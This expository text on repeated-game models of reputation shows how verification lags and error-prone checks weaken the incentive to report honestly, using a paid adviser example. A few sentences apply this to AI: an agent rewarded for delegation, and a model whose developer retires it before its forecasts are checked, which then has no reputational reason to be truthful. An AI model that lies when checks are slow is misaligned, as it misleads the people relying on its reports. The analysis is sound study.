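# Delayed and noisy verification as a limit on reputation for honest reporting

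## Why future trust can keep a reporter honest

People often have to act on a claim before anyone can tell whether it is true. Investors buy shares on the strength of a company's accounts, and a minister approves a bridge on an official's estimate of its cost. The party that makes the claim is the reporter, and the party that must decide whether to act on it is the receiver. The reporter usually knows more and may profit from distorting the truth. Even where no contract or court prevents this, the reporter may stay honest in order to be believed next time. *Reputational discipline* is the incentive to report honestly that comes only from the fear of losing future trust. Economists study it with repeated games, which are models in which players face the same decision many times and can respond to what happened before. The incentive is only as strong as the checking behind it, because a reporter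 loses no trust over a lie that nobody discovers.

An adviser tells her clients at the start of each quarter whether a company will meet its sales target, and they buy or sell that day. We assume she knows the answer, so a wrong forecast can only be a lie. The company publishes its figures at the end of the quarter, just before her next report. Clients pay her $10,000 a quarter for as long as they believe her. The company wants a higher share price now, so it offers her another $10,000 to forecast good sales whatever she knows. If this quarter were her last, she would take the money, and clients who understood her position would not listen to her. But she hopes to sell advice next quarter too, and by then the clients will have seen the figures and will know whether she lied.

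### The repeated reporting game

In each period the reporter learns the truth and makes a report, receivers decide whether to act on it, and then everyone sees the truth. While receivers believe her, she earns v for an honest report and v + g for a lie, where v is the value of trust and g is the gain from lying. Receivers believe every report until they catch a false one. After that they never believe her again, and she earns nothing.

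To compare money now with money later, the reporter uses a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight she puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. A payoff two periods away has weight δ², and so on. Permanent honesty is therefore worth

v + δv + δ²v + … = v / (1 − δ).

A lie today brings v + g and then nothing. She stays honest if v/(1 − δ) is at least v + g. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives the benchmark for verification that is immediate and never wrong:

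δ ≥ g / (g + v).

If lying now would not benefit the reporter, waiting to lie would not help either, because she faces the same trade-off in every period as long as she has always reported honestly.

The adviser's bribe equals her fee, so g = v and the threshold for δ is 0.5. If the company raises its offer to $40,000, then g = 4v and the threshold rises to 0.8. She takes the bribe when it exceeds the present value of the future trust she puts at risk, δv/(1 − δ). That value is one quarterly fee when δ is 0.5 and four quarterly fees when δ is 0.8.

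The same threshold appears in textbook examples on other subjects. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, works through a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other although both would be better off cooperating. Cooperation pays 5 a period, a single betrayal pays 10, and every later period pays 0. Here again g = v, so the critical δ is 0.5, equivalent to a discount rate of 100 percent per period. Rasmusen concludes that only extremely impatient players would feel much temptation, but this depends on the payoffs he chose. In general the critical discount rate is v/g, so it falls to 25 percent at g = 4v and to 5 percent at g = 20v, which is not extreme. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, describes a seller who charges 1 for a product and can save an effort cost e by making a bad one. In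 that case v is 1 − e and g is e, and trust holds if δ is greater than e.

Solving the inequality for v gives the least a reporter must earn from being believed to stay honest, which is the gain from lying times the discount rate. In Rasmusen's version of a model by Klein and Leffler (1981), this minimum appears as a price premium. Buyers must permanently pay a firm more than its costs, or the firm has no reason to keep up its quality. Similarly, an adviser whose fee barely covers her expenses loses little if clients stop believing her.

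Receivers could not lower the threshold by using a different rule, because the worst they can do to a reporter is ignore her forever, and the basic game already assumes that they do. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) show how sharp such a threshold can be. In their prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium for any δ below one half is betrayal in every period, but permanent cooperation becomes possible at exactly one half.

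### What goes into the discount factor

δ is patience, in the everyday sense, multiplied by the probability that there will be a next period. Suppose the adviser values next quarter's money at 0.95 of this quarter's. If she is certain to stay in business, her δ is 0.95 and she turns down the $40,000. If the same adviser, with the same character and tastes, has a one in five chance of leaving the trade each quarter, her δ falls to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and she takes the money.

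Whether future trust can keep the reporter honest depends a good deal on how the game ends. Rasmusen explains that a game with a constant chance of stopping behaves like one that never ends, because a player who has survived to any given date has as much to look forward to as at the start. If the last period is known, however, the reporter lies in it because she has no future trust to protect, and receivers ignore her. She also lies in the period before that, since receivers will ignore her in the last period whatever she does. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so she is never honest. This also happens when the ending is uncertain but everyone knows a date by which it must have come.

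δ also depends on the length of a period. Someone who weighs next year at 0.9 weighs next month at about 0.99. If the ratio of g to v is the same, she therefore needs far less patience to stay honest when reports and checks are monthly than when they are yearly.

### One client or a queue of strangers

The adviser is a long-run player, which means she stays for many periods and cares about the future. Her receivers may be short-run players, who act once and care only about the present. Most readers of a forecast or buyers of a share, for example, meet the reporter once. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, show that this limits what a relationship can achieve, because a short-run player always does what is best today. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous moves, the short-run player betrays in every round, so the long-run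 player does too.

The reporting game avoids that collapse because receivers get their best immediate payoff by acting on an honest report and ignoring a known liar. The threshold g/(g + v) therefore stays the same when a series of strangers replaces the single client, provided that each stranger knows the reporter's record.

That proviso may not hold in practice. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, studies players who see only their neighbours' moves and must pass on news of misconduct by word of mouth, though some may spread false news. Patience can sustain cooperation for every set of payoffs only if the network stays connected after any single player is removed. Otherwise, a player who links two parts of the network can stop the news from passing between them. Cabral points out that a liar can more simply return under a new name. To deter her, a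 fresh start must cost at least g/δ, which is about $11,100 for a $10,000 bribe and a δ of 0.9.

### What patience makes possible

The reporting game is one instance of a general result called the folk theorem. Under this theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than it could secure alone. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a version for players who discount the future, with a technical condition when there are more than two players. As with the adviser, any one-time gain is small compared with a long enough future, so the threat of losing that future can sustain almost any arrangement.

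The equilibria that the theorem allows include bad ones. Suppose the clients ignore everything the adviser tells them, and she, knowing this, writes whatever she is paid to write. Neither side can do better by changing course alone, so this is an equilibrium, even at δ = 0.99. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, describe a firm that earns 1 a period if customers expect poor work from it and 2 if they expect good work and get it. For a sufficiently patient firm, every average payoff from 1 to 2 is an equilibrium payoff. Rasmusen calls it meaningless to claim that a particular behaviour arises in equilibrium in such a game, unless one can justify it on other grounds. A δ above g/(g + v) therefore means that reputation *can* keep a reporter honest, but whether it does depends on what receivers expect and how they respond, which the theorem does not determine.

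The threat of punishment may also not be credible. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) studies a long-serving official who advises an elected politician. The politician cannot replace the official and has no other source of information. If the truth always comes out, the politician can sustain full honesty by threatening to stop listening for good after one detected lie. But carrying out the threat would hurt both of them, so the official has reason to expect the politician to relent. Once Kivinen and Kuzmics require that the two never both prefer to renegotiate, the politician can no longer get anywhere near his best outcome. He has to give way on some decisions in exchange for honest advice.

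The objection seems right for close relationships, and it raises the threshold. If g = v and receivers stop punishing the reporter after two periods, the threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. If they stop after one, no δ below 1 is enough. The benchmark is best read as the least patience that could keep a reporter honest.

### Two meanings of reputation

So far "reputation" has meant a rule under which receivers trust the reporter until she lies, then withdraw that trust. It can also mean a belief about what the reporter is like. Cabral would use "trust" when people expect someone to *do* something and "reputation" when they believe someone to *be* something. Most authors use "reputation" for both.

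Under a rule, a good record carries no information. Mailath and Samuelson point out that in the standard repeated game, a firm may have done good work a thousand times, and customers still have no more reason to expect good work than on the first day. People don't usually think about records this way. The belief approach fixes this by supposing that reporters come in types. A type is a fixed trait, such as always being honest, that receivers are unsure of and learn about from experience. Each report that checks out raises their confidence. In Mailath and Samuelson's example, even a small initial chance of the right type rules out the equilibria in which a patient firm earns a payoff close to 1.

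When trust rests on beliefs about a reporter's type, an opportunist may be tempted to imitate an honest type for years and then exploit the trust this builds. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analyses how accurate information builds credibility and when a reporter gains by exploiting it. *The Confidence Game* (2026) applies a related trade-off to an AI agent that earns a reward whenever people delegate to it.

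Including honest types in a model does not guarantee trust either. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) consider a firm that announces how much effort it will make, while customers can see only whether it kept its word in the past. In one equilibrium, both honest and opportunistic firms promise low effort and deliver it, but customers stay away, so the firm earns nothing by keeping its word. Promising more would only arouse suspicion, because customers think opportunists are more likely to make such promises. This equilibrium disappears if customers think there is a small chance that the firm has no choice of action in a given period, because then even a promise of high effort might come from an honest firm.

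### When checks come late or go wrong

The argument so far assumes that receivers learn the truth before the next report and never misread it, as was the case for the adviser's clients. If she had forecast sales five years ahead, she could have collected fees and bribes for five years before anyone knew, and the prospect of losing their trust would have deterred her less. The *verification lag* is the time between a report and when receivers learn whether it was true. The longer the lag, the more patient a reporter must be for future trust to keep her honest.

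Checks can also be wrong. A check may miss a lie, which makes lying less risky, or it may make an honest report look like a lie. For example, the adviser may tell clients what she knows, but then a factory burns down and the company misses its target. If clients drop her for that, they punish honesty, but if they let it pass, a liar can later use the same excuse.

Repeated-game theory can quantify the problems of delayed and noisy verification, given its assumptions about how people reason. Laboratory experiments test those assumptions by having people play such games with delayed or noisy information. Field records are messier but involve real careers, including those of auditors whose clients turned out to have committed fraud and scientists who had papers retracted. Researchers have also begun to test language models in the role of reporter. AI developers' own claims provide another record,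 though outsiders often check them late or not at all.

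## How late verification raises the patience that honesty needs

Suppose the adviser still reports every quarter and clients learn the truth about every report without error, but late. The verification lag L is the number of further reports she makes before clients learn the truth about a given report. In the basic game L is 0. If the company publishes its figures one quarter later, L is 1, and clients must decide whether to act on her second report before they learn the truth about the first.

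### Why one lie leads to more

Clients discover the adviser's first lie L + 1 quarters after she tells it, and from then on they ignore her whatever else she has done. Any other lie she tells before that discovery would come to light after the first, when she has no trust left to lose, so she collects another bribe without losing anything more. If she gains by lying once, she therefore gains by lying in all L + 1 quarters in which clients still believe her.

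She therefore compares permanent honesty, worth v/(1 − δ), with L + 1 periods of lying followed by nothing:

(v + g)(1 + δ + … + δ^L) = (v + g)(1 − δ^(L+1)) / (1 − δ).

Honesty is at least as good if v ≥ (v + g)(1 − δ^(L+1)). Dividing by v + g and rearranging gives

δ^(L+1) ≥ g / (g + v).

The right-hand side is the same as without delay. On the left, δ^(L+1) is the weight she puts today on the first payment she would lose, and this weight shrinks with each additional period of lag.

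| Lag L | Least δ if g = v | The same threshold as a discount rate per period | Least δ if g = 4v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 41% | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 15% | 0.96 |
| 11 | 0.94 | 6% | 0.98 |

If the adviser forecasts sales five years ahead, she makes 19 more reports before clients can check the first one, and when g = v, the threshold is about 0.97. With her δ of 0.95, she would refuse the $10,000 bribe if clients could check her reports each quarter, but she takes it when they have to wait five years.

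This assumes that all her reports take equally long to check. If she also makes forecasts that clients can check within the quarter, she has a reason to keep those honest for a while, because a lie in one of them would end her fees before clients discovered the older lie. Her record on these forecasts may therefore be perfect while she is lying in the ones that take longer to check.

Economists who study price-fixing obtain the same numbers. Rival firms can keep prices high without an explicit agreement if each expects undercutting to start a price war. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) consider two firms that share a market equally. A firm that undercuts its rival doubles its profit, so g = v, and keeps the extra profit for T periods before the rival can react. The critical δ is (1/2)^(1/T), which matches the column for g = v when T = L + 1. Ivaldi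 and colleagues also mention that the US government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among suppliers. Larger, less frequent auctions gave each supplier more to gain from undercutting and delayed any retaliation. Large stakes and slow feedback would weaken honest reporting in the same way.

Higher fees can make up for delay, but the fee required rises quickly as the delay grows. Solving the condition for v gives a minimum fee of g(δ^−(L+1) − 1). With a $10,000 bribe and a δ of 0.95, the adviser must earn at least $526 a quarter if clients learn the truth immediately, about $2,280 if they learn it after a year, and about $17,900 after five years. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derives a similar price premium for sellers who could gain by cutting quality before buyers notice. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality,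 and Seller Reputation*, argues that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards quality with a lag. Sellers who choose their quality once and for all set it lower than they would if buyers were fully informed.

### The longest tolerable lag

It is often easier to measure the lag in years. Let T be the lag, let v and g be amounts per year, and suppose that reports are frequent enough to treat time as continuous. Let r be the yearly discount rate plus the yearly chance that the reporter leaves. A dollar T years from now then has weight e^(−rT), which takes the place of δ^(L+1). She stays honest if e^(−rT) is at least g/(g + v), or equivalently if

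T ≤ ln(1 + v/g) / r,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose she discounts the future at 5 percent a year and has a 5 percent chance of leaving each year, so that r = 0.1. If v = g, the longest tolerable lag is 6.9 years, which is the time it takes for the weight of a future dollar to fall by half. If her chance of leaving is 15 percent, r is 0.2 and the limit falls to about 3.5 years.

The limit responds much more to r than to the value of trust, v. Halving r always doubles the limit. Starting from v = g, v must rise to 3g to double the limit and to 7g to triple it. If the gain from lying, g, is four times v, she tolerates a lag of only 2.2 years at r = 0.1.

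Ivaldi and colleagues show that steady market growth acts like a higher discount factor, because it makes future profits larger relative to present ones. If the adviser's fees and bribes both grow by 3 percent a year, we can subtract 0.03 from r, and the limit for v = g rises from 6.9 to 9.9 years. If they both shrink by 3 percent a year, the limit falls to 5.3 years.

Reporting more often makes honesty easier only if the checks also speed up. If the delay in years stays the same, moving from yearly to monthly reports raises δ but also multiplies by twelve the number of reports she can make before the truth comes out, and the two effects cancel exactly.

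### A single large temptation

So far the adviser could profit from lying in every period. Some reporters face a serious temptation only once, such as an engineer whom a contractor offers a large sum to approve one unsafe bridge. Let G be this single gain. After the lie, the engineer goes back to honest work, since nobody is offering another bribe, and earns v a year until the truth comes out after T years. What she loses is the income after that date, so she stays honest if

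G ≤ v·e^(−rT) / r.

Suppose she earns $40,000 a year and r is 0.1. Her future income is then worth $400,000 today. If the truth would come out at once, she refuses any bribe up to that amount, but a larger one would tempt her. With a lag of five years the limit falls to about $243,000, with ten years to $147,000 and with twenty years to $54,000.

She can resist a one-time bribe at much longer delays than a repeated one. If the contractor offers her one year's income once, she refuses it unless the truth takes more than 23 years to come out. If someone offers her the same amount every year, the limit is 6.9 years. A longer delay postpones her loss of income in both cases, but when the offer recurs, it also gives her more time to collect bribes. Over 6.9 years, the bribes have a present value of $200,000, the same as the income she stands to lose.

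The formula for T suits a reporter with a constant reason to shade every report, such as a fund manager who values illiquid assets each quarter, while the condition on G suits one who is rarely tempted but for whom a single decision is worth a great deal. In either case the reporter must know roughly how long the truth will take to emerge, and the calculation changes if she expects to be gone by then.

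### Reports that mature after the reporter leaves

Suppose the adviser will retire in ten years and her forecasts take four years to check. Clients will learn whether the forecasts from her last four years were right only after she has retired. By then they can no longer punish her by ignoring her advice, so the threat of losing their trust gives her no reason to make those forecasts honestly, however patient she is.

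A known retirement date weakens the deterrent much more than a steady risk of leaving does. If the adviser has a 5 percent chance of leaving each year, she still has about an 82 percent chance of being at work when a four-year forecast matures, so most of the deterrent remains. If her retirement date is fixed, there is no deterrent for any such forecast she makes in her final four years. An AI model that its developer retires before anyone has checked its forecasts is in the same position.

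How far the damage spreads depends on what clients know. If they believe her until they catch a lie, the lag condition above still applies to her earlier reports. If she stays honest now, she can still lie profitably for four years at the end. If she starts lying early, she gets those four years of profits sooner but loses the honest income she would have earned in between.

However, clients who know when she will retire will not believe her in her last four years, so she has no trust to lose during that time. A lie told in the four years before that would come out when clients were already ignoring her. It would not hurt her, so clients should not believe her in those years either. As in the basic game with a known last period, the same reasoning extends back to the start of her career, but here four years at a time.

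### Splitting a delayed game into threads

The reporting game is simple enough to solve directly. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2014), in *Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags*, study delay in repeated games more generally and prove versions of the folk theorem for them. In one of their examples, coauthors submit a paper every period and learn how good it was, and so how hard the others worked on it, only when the editor's letter arrives.

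In the simplest case, every player receives all the information about a period within K further periods. Fudenberg and colleagues divide the game into K + 1 threads and have players respond only to what happened earlier in the same thread. With quarterly reports and K = 3, for example, there are four threads, one for each season. When clients decide whether to believe a spring forecast, they consider only earlier spring forecasts, and by then they know the truth about all of them. The spring thread is therefore a repeated game without delay, but its periods are a year apart, so its discount factor is δ^(K+1), or δ⁴ here.

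Delay therefore does not remove any outcome that patient players could sustain without it, but they need more patience to sustain it. If an outcome is possible in the undelayed game at every discount factor above 0.5, it is possible with K = 3 whenever δ⁴ is above 0.5, or δ is above about 0.84. For the reporting game, the same reasoning gives the lag threshold again.

The two derivations give the same threshold even though the penalties differ. In the original calculation, clients stop believing everything the adviser says after one detected lie. With threads, if she is caught in a false spring forecast, she loses only their trust in her spring forecasts. The milder penalty deters her just as well, because under the harsher one she has nothing more to lose after the first lie, so she goes on to lie in every season. No penalty can lower the threshold further, because she can always lie in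 every report until clients can first react. Ivaldi and colleagues find the same equivalence among firms. Two firms that compete in every period but whose prices stay fixed for T periods need exactly as much patience to keep prices high as two firms that compete only once every T periods.

Threads work because the same decision recurs on schedule. *Games with Delays* (Berwanger and van den Bogaard, 2015) extends the idea to games that move between states, each with a different decision. A thread can then resume only when the game returns to the state where the thread stopped, which may take arbitrarily long. This makes it hard to guarantee anything for players who discount the future. The paper instead uses payoff measures such as the long-run average, which is unaffected by what happens in any finite opening stretch. Its result is therefore of limited use for an impatient reporter whose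 opportunities recur irregularly, such as someone who forecasts financial crises.

### When there is no limit on the lag

The separation into threads no longer works if lags have no upper limit. However far apart a thread's periods are, some information may arrive after the thread has resumed, and some may never arrive. Players then cannot be sure what the others have seen. Fudenberg and colleagues prove two further theorems for this case, each with extra assumptions.

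One theorem covers two-player games in which each player sees the other's actions almost without error if the information arrives. The probability that it never arrives must be small, because otherwise a player could often cheat without the other ever knowing. Fudenberg and colleagues construct strategies that remain optimal whatever a player believes about very late information, but they do not know whether the result extends to more than two players.

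The other theorem allows any number of players and noisy signals. The players all get the same signal about a period, though it may reach them at different times and may never reach some of them. They must be able to send each other messages that arrive immediately or within a fixed time. The signals must be informative enough to distinguish one player's misconduct from another's, and the chance that a player never receives a given signal must again be small. A player who has seen nothing must also think it unlikely that everyone else has seen nothing.

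That last assumption keeps the messages honest. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and colleagues construct, cooperation ends for good if nobody reports a signal or if the reports conflict, so a player who believed that nobody had seen a signal would be tempted to invent one to keep cooperation going. Even with all these assumptions, the theorem covers only outcomes that every player prefers to the single-round equilibrium.

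These conditions seem hard to meet for many kinds of report. A forecast may be too vague to verify, and a company may close before anyone audits its accounts. If this happens often, a lie may never be discovered, and delay is no longer the only problem.

### When some receivers learn sooner than others

In *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, Kinateder (2009) studies players who see each other's actions perfectly but after fixed delays, which may differ from pair to pair. He proves a folk theorem for this case as well.

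He also works through a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which two players see each other's actions one period late but see the third player's immediately, as he does theirs. Each player earns 3 when all cooperate. A player who betrays the others earns 4 at first, then 2 while someone is still cooperating, and 1 once everybody has stopped. Cooperation needs a δ of at least 1/3 without delay, but the one-period delay raises this minimum to 0.414 for the two players who see each other late.

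In this game, the threshold stays below 0.5 however long the delays are, if at least one other player sees each action immediately. That player's response already cuts the cheater's income from 4 to 2, so delay postpones only part of the penalty. In the reporting game, no client learns anything until the lag ends, and the threshold approaches 1 as the lag grows. A few well-informed clients who react quickly could therefore limit the harm from delay if they provide enough of the reporter's income.

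Kinateder's example also shows that delay can remove equilibria at a given δ. At δ = 0.4, the three players can sustain full cooperation only without delay. Under certain conditions, he finds such losses more generally for strategies that are optimal whatever a player believes about actions not yet seen. The published version, *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013), presents the loss only for an example and notes that players can do better by also using what they have privately observed, so it is unclear how common such losses are in other games. In the reporting game with g = v and L = 4, every δ from 0.50 up to about 0.87 supports permanent honesty only without the lag. However, *Reputation and Information Lag* (Obara and Bhaskar, 2019) shows that a lag can help when the signals are noisy.

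### Why "patient enough" may not be enough

Kinateder writes, correctly, that patient enough players do not mind learning the history of the game gradually. But the folk theorems take the lag as given, and how patient the players must be depends on that lag. For any finite lag, some δ below 1 is high enough. Even with a lag of 99 periods, a reporter with g = v stays honest if her δ is at least 0.993.

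An actual reporter's patience is a given. Her δ depends on her circumstances and her prospects of staying in the job, while the lag depends on what she reports about. For every δ below 1, there is some lag beyond which she will lie. This is compatible with the folk theorems, which do not settle whether a given person is patient enough for a given lag.

Obara and Bhaskar note that Fudenberg and colleagues consider only the limit in which δ approaches 1. Fudenberg and colleagues expect their results to survive if longer lags become somewhat more likely as players become more patient, but do not know how rapid an increase the results could accommodate. In the reporting game, with v and g fixed, honesty requires L + 1 to be at most ln(1 + v/g)/ln(1/δ). As δ approaches 1, halving the distance between δ and 1 roughly doubles the number of periods of lag that the reporter can tolerate, so she eventually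 lies if the lag grows faster than that.

Determining what players can achieve at a fixed δ is generally hard, and *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) describes it as a long-standing question. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a limit on the strength of players' incentives that depends on patience, the precision of monitoring, and how much payoffs vary in equilibrium. It also proves a folk theorem in which patience and precision can change at the same time. The paper studies imprecise rather than late information, but delay also needs to be analyzed together with patience. With r = 0.1 and v = g, the same reporter is patient enough to be honest about forecasts that clients can check after three years, but not about forecasts that take ten.

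## What missed lies and false alarms cost an honest reporter

Suppose now that the adviser's clients check every forecast before they read the next one, but the check can be wrong. They cannot see what she knew when she wrote the forecast, only whether the company met its target. That depends partly on luck, so the result can match a lie or, after a factory fire for example, contradict an honest forecast. A forecast is flagged when the result contradicts it. The detection probability q is the chance that a false report is flagged, and the false-alarm probability p is the chance that an honest report is flagged. Economists call this *imperfect public monitoring*, a setting in which everyone sees the same signal about past conduct but the signal can be wrong.

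Missed lies weaken the deterrent against lying, but a reporter's patience can make up for that. False alarms cost an honest reporter part of her income. If her receivers are short-run players and the error rates are fixed, she cannot recover that income, however patient she is.

### Lies that nobody catches

Take a check that never accuses an honest reporter, so that p = 0, but catches only some lies. Clients stop believing the adviser for good after one flag. A lie brings her g at once and, with probability q, costs her all her future income, which is worth δv/(1 − δ) today. She stays honest if g is at most qδv/(1 − δ), or equivalently if

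δ ≥ g / (g + qv).

| Detection probability q | Least δ if g = v | Least δ if g = 4v | Least quarterly fee for a $10,000 bribe at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | $526 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.89 | $1,053 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.94 | $2,105 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.98 | $5,263 |

If a lie goes unnoticed, the adviser's next lie is as risky as the last. With a verification lag, once she has lied, further lies add no risk until clients find out. Missed lies therefore raise the threshold less sharply than a lag does. The highest discount rate at which she stays honest is qv/g, so halving q halves that rate and doubles the fee she needs.

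For any q above zero, a high enough δ below 1 keeps the adviser honest. With a δ of 0.95 and a bribe equal to her fee, she stays honest as long as clients catch at least one lie in 19. Clients' failure to catch every lie doesn't reduce her income while she is honest, because she never draws a flag and earns v every quarter.

### Why honest reporters must sometimes lose trust

The check now makes both kinds of error, flagging only 40 percent of false forecasts and wrongly flagging 10 percent of honest ones. The adviser still earns $10,000 a quarter, and the company offers her $5,000 to lie.

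Lying raises the adviser's chance of a flag by 0.3, so to deter her from taking the $5,000 bribe, each flag must cost her at least $5,000/0.3, or about $16,700, in future income. But she also draws a flag in one quarter out of ten when she is honest, so she loses about $1,670 a quarter on average. Her clients may be quite sure that she was honest, since in this equilibrium she always is, but they still have to punish her for each flag because otherwise she would take the bribe.

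Obara and Bhaskar set out the general calculation for a firm and its customers. Set v = 1, and let V be the reporter's best average payoff per period, with later periods discounted. After a flag, receivers stop believing her for good with probability π, and otherwise carry on as before. Then

V = (1 − δ) + δ[(1 − p)V + p(1 − π)V].

To deter a lie, the expected loss from the extra flags must be at least as large as the gain. In the best equilibrium the two are equal, because any larger π would punish honest reports more than deterrence requires:

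(1 − δ)g = δ(q − p)πV.

Using the second equation to eliminate π from the first gives

V = 1 − g / (q/p − 1),

where a verification lag would make the subtracted term smaller. In the example, g is 0.5 and q/p is 4, so V is 0.83, or about $8,330 a quarter.

δ has dropped out of the formula. A more patient adviser has more to lose from permanent distrust, so clients can impose it less often. They need a π of 0.105 if her δ is 0.95, but only 0.020 if it is 0.99. Since losing their trust hurts her more in the second case, the average cost to her is the same.

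This equilibrium exists only if the reporter is patient enough. *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2007) derives the same best payoff and the patience it requires. With v = 1, the condition becomes δ ≥ g/(g(1 − p) + q − p), which is 0.67 in the example. If δ is lower, even permanent distrust after every flag would not deter her from lying. Increasing δ beyond 0.67 leaves her payoff at 0.83.

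If false alarms are common enough, no such equilibrium exists at any δ. Suppose 30 percent of honest forecasts draw a flag and detection stays at 40 percent. Lying now raises the chance of a flag by only 0.1, so each flag must cost the adviser $50,000 to deter lying. An honest adviser would then lose an average of $15,000 a quarter to false alarms, more than her fee. The formula gives V = −0.5, but she can always get 0 by letting clients ignore her. In general, honest reporting requires q/p > 1 + g/v. If the bribe equals the fee, a lie must be more than twice as likely as an honest report to draw a flag.

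Clients are unlikely to decide at random whether to drop an adviser, but they could ignore her for a while. At a δ of 0.95, ignoring her for three quarters after each flag deters her from lying, and she earns an average of 0.79. Two quarters would not quite be enough to deter her. If clients dropped her for good at the first flag, she would be honest but earn only 0.34, because she would lose her business to a false flag after ten quarters on average.

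### How much proof to demand

Clients can also decide how bad a result must be before they hold it against her. Suppose sales differ from an honest forecast by a normally distributed random amount, and a lie raises the average shortfall by one standard deviation. With g = 0.5 and v = 1, a stricter standard of proof has the following effects.

| Shortfall that counts as a flag | p | q | Best average payoff | Least δ |
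|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.023 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.0013 | 0.023 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

A strict standard, under which clients act only on very large shortfalls, protects the honest adviser because such shortfalls are much more common after lies. But it also lets most lies pass, so clients must respond more harshly to the few they catch, and a harsher response deters only a patient adviser. Fudenberg and Levine show that the best rule makes q/p as large as the adviser's patience allows.

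This qualifies the claim that patience does not help. If there are only finitely many signals, q/p has an upper limit and the honest reporter always loses something. If the evidence can be arbitrarily conclusive, as with the normal distribution, her loss can approach zero as δ approaches 1. There is probably a limit to how conclusive real evidence can be. A factory fire is as likely after an honest forecast as after a lie, so if fires cause most of the very large shortfalls, demanding a larger shortfall does not make the evidence stronger.

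### Why checking more often may not help

Shorter periods bring δ closer to 1, which makes honesty easier when there is no noise, but with noise they also give clients less evidence to judge in each period. Fudenberg and Levine shrink the period towards zero and find that the outcome depends on the form the evidence takes.

Random accusations remain useful however often clients look. If they arrive four times as often when the adviser is lying, her best payoff is again 0.83 when g = 0.5. But if the only news is favourable, such as an independent confirmation that comes more often when she is honest, clients have to penalise her when no news comes. On almost every day no news comes even if she is honest, so they would punish her constantly, and in the limit no trust survives. Trust also collapses if clients watch a running figure, such as total sales, and lying changes its trend but not its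 volatility, because one day's change in the trend is too small to stand out from the noise. If lying makes the figure more volatile, however, a patient adviser can earn almost the full value of trust.

### What counts as a better check

Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, shows that better signals enlarge the set of payoffs that players can reach in equilibrium when they do not randomise their actions. Every payoff possible with the worse signal remains possible with the better one. One signal is better than another, in the sense defined by the statistician David Blackwell, if someone could produce the second from the first by adding random errors.

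The check with p = 0.1 and q = 0.4 is better in this sense than the one with p = 0.3 and q = 0.4. A clerk could turn the better check into the worse one by randomly discarding 40 percent of its flags and flagging about 27 percent of the reports it cleared. With g = 0.5 and v = 1, honest reporting is possible only with the better check.

Many changes to a check reduce one error but increase the other, so they are not improvements in Blackwell's sense. Suppose a stricter auditor catches 80 percent of lies instead of 40, but accuses 30 percent of honest reporters instead of 10. The minimum δ falls from 0.67 to 0.59, so less patient reporters can be trusted, but the best payoff for an honest reporter falls from 0.83 to 0.70. Kandori's theorem cannot be used to rank these two auditors, and the better choice depends on how patient the reporters are.

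His result also concerns what is possible, not what will happen. The larger set still contains the equilibrium in which nobody listens.

### When the receiver stays too

The reporter's loss so far comes from how clients punish her. When they ignore her, she loses her fee and they lose her advice, so the value of the relationship disappears. If the client is also a long-run player, the client and reporter can transfer value between them instead of losing it.

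Suppose the adviser has a single permanent client. He pays her a basic fee of about $11,670 a quarter, and after each flag she owes him discounts worth $16,700 in total over later quarters. A lie still costs her as much as it brings in. An honest adviser gives the client $1,670 a quarter in discounts on average, but the higher basic fee makes up for it. This might work even at p = 0.3, with a basic fee of $25,000 and discounts of $50,000 per flag. A run of false alarms would then leave her with a very large debt, so she must be patient enough to work it off rather than leave.

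Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved in 1994 that this approach works very generally. As Fudenberg and Levine explain, the folk theorem still holds when public monitoring is imperfect, provided all players are long-run and the signals satisfy certain conditions. Sufficiently patient players can then get as close as they like to any payoff the theorem covers. The equilibria use *public strategies*, in which each player's actions depend only on signals everyone has seen, not on the player's private memory of past actions.

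*Individual full rank* requires each of a player's possible actions to produce a distribution of signals that no mixture of the player's other actions could reproduce. *Pairwise full rank* requires that the players can also use the signals to tell one player's misconduct from another's. Without this, they would not know whom to compensate and at whose expense.

If two advisers write a joint forecast and it turns out wrong, clients cannot tell which of them shaded it. Pairwise full rank, the condition that lets observers distinguish one player's deviations from another's, requires at least three different signals when two players have two actions each. A record of right and wrong forecasts provides only two, so it is not enough. The problem is smaller with one adviser and one client whose payments are visible, because only the adviser's conduct is in doubt.

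The theorem does not depend on how informative the signals are, as long as they meet these conditions, because δ can be as close to 1 as necessary. As players become more patient, they can spread each transfer over a longer period, so a single flag changes their prospects only slightly and wastes almost nothing.

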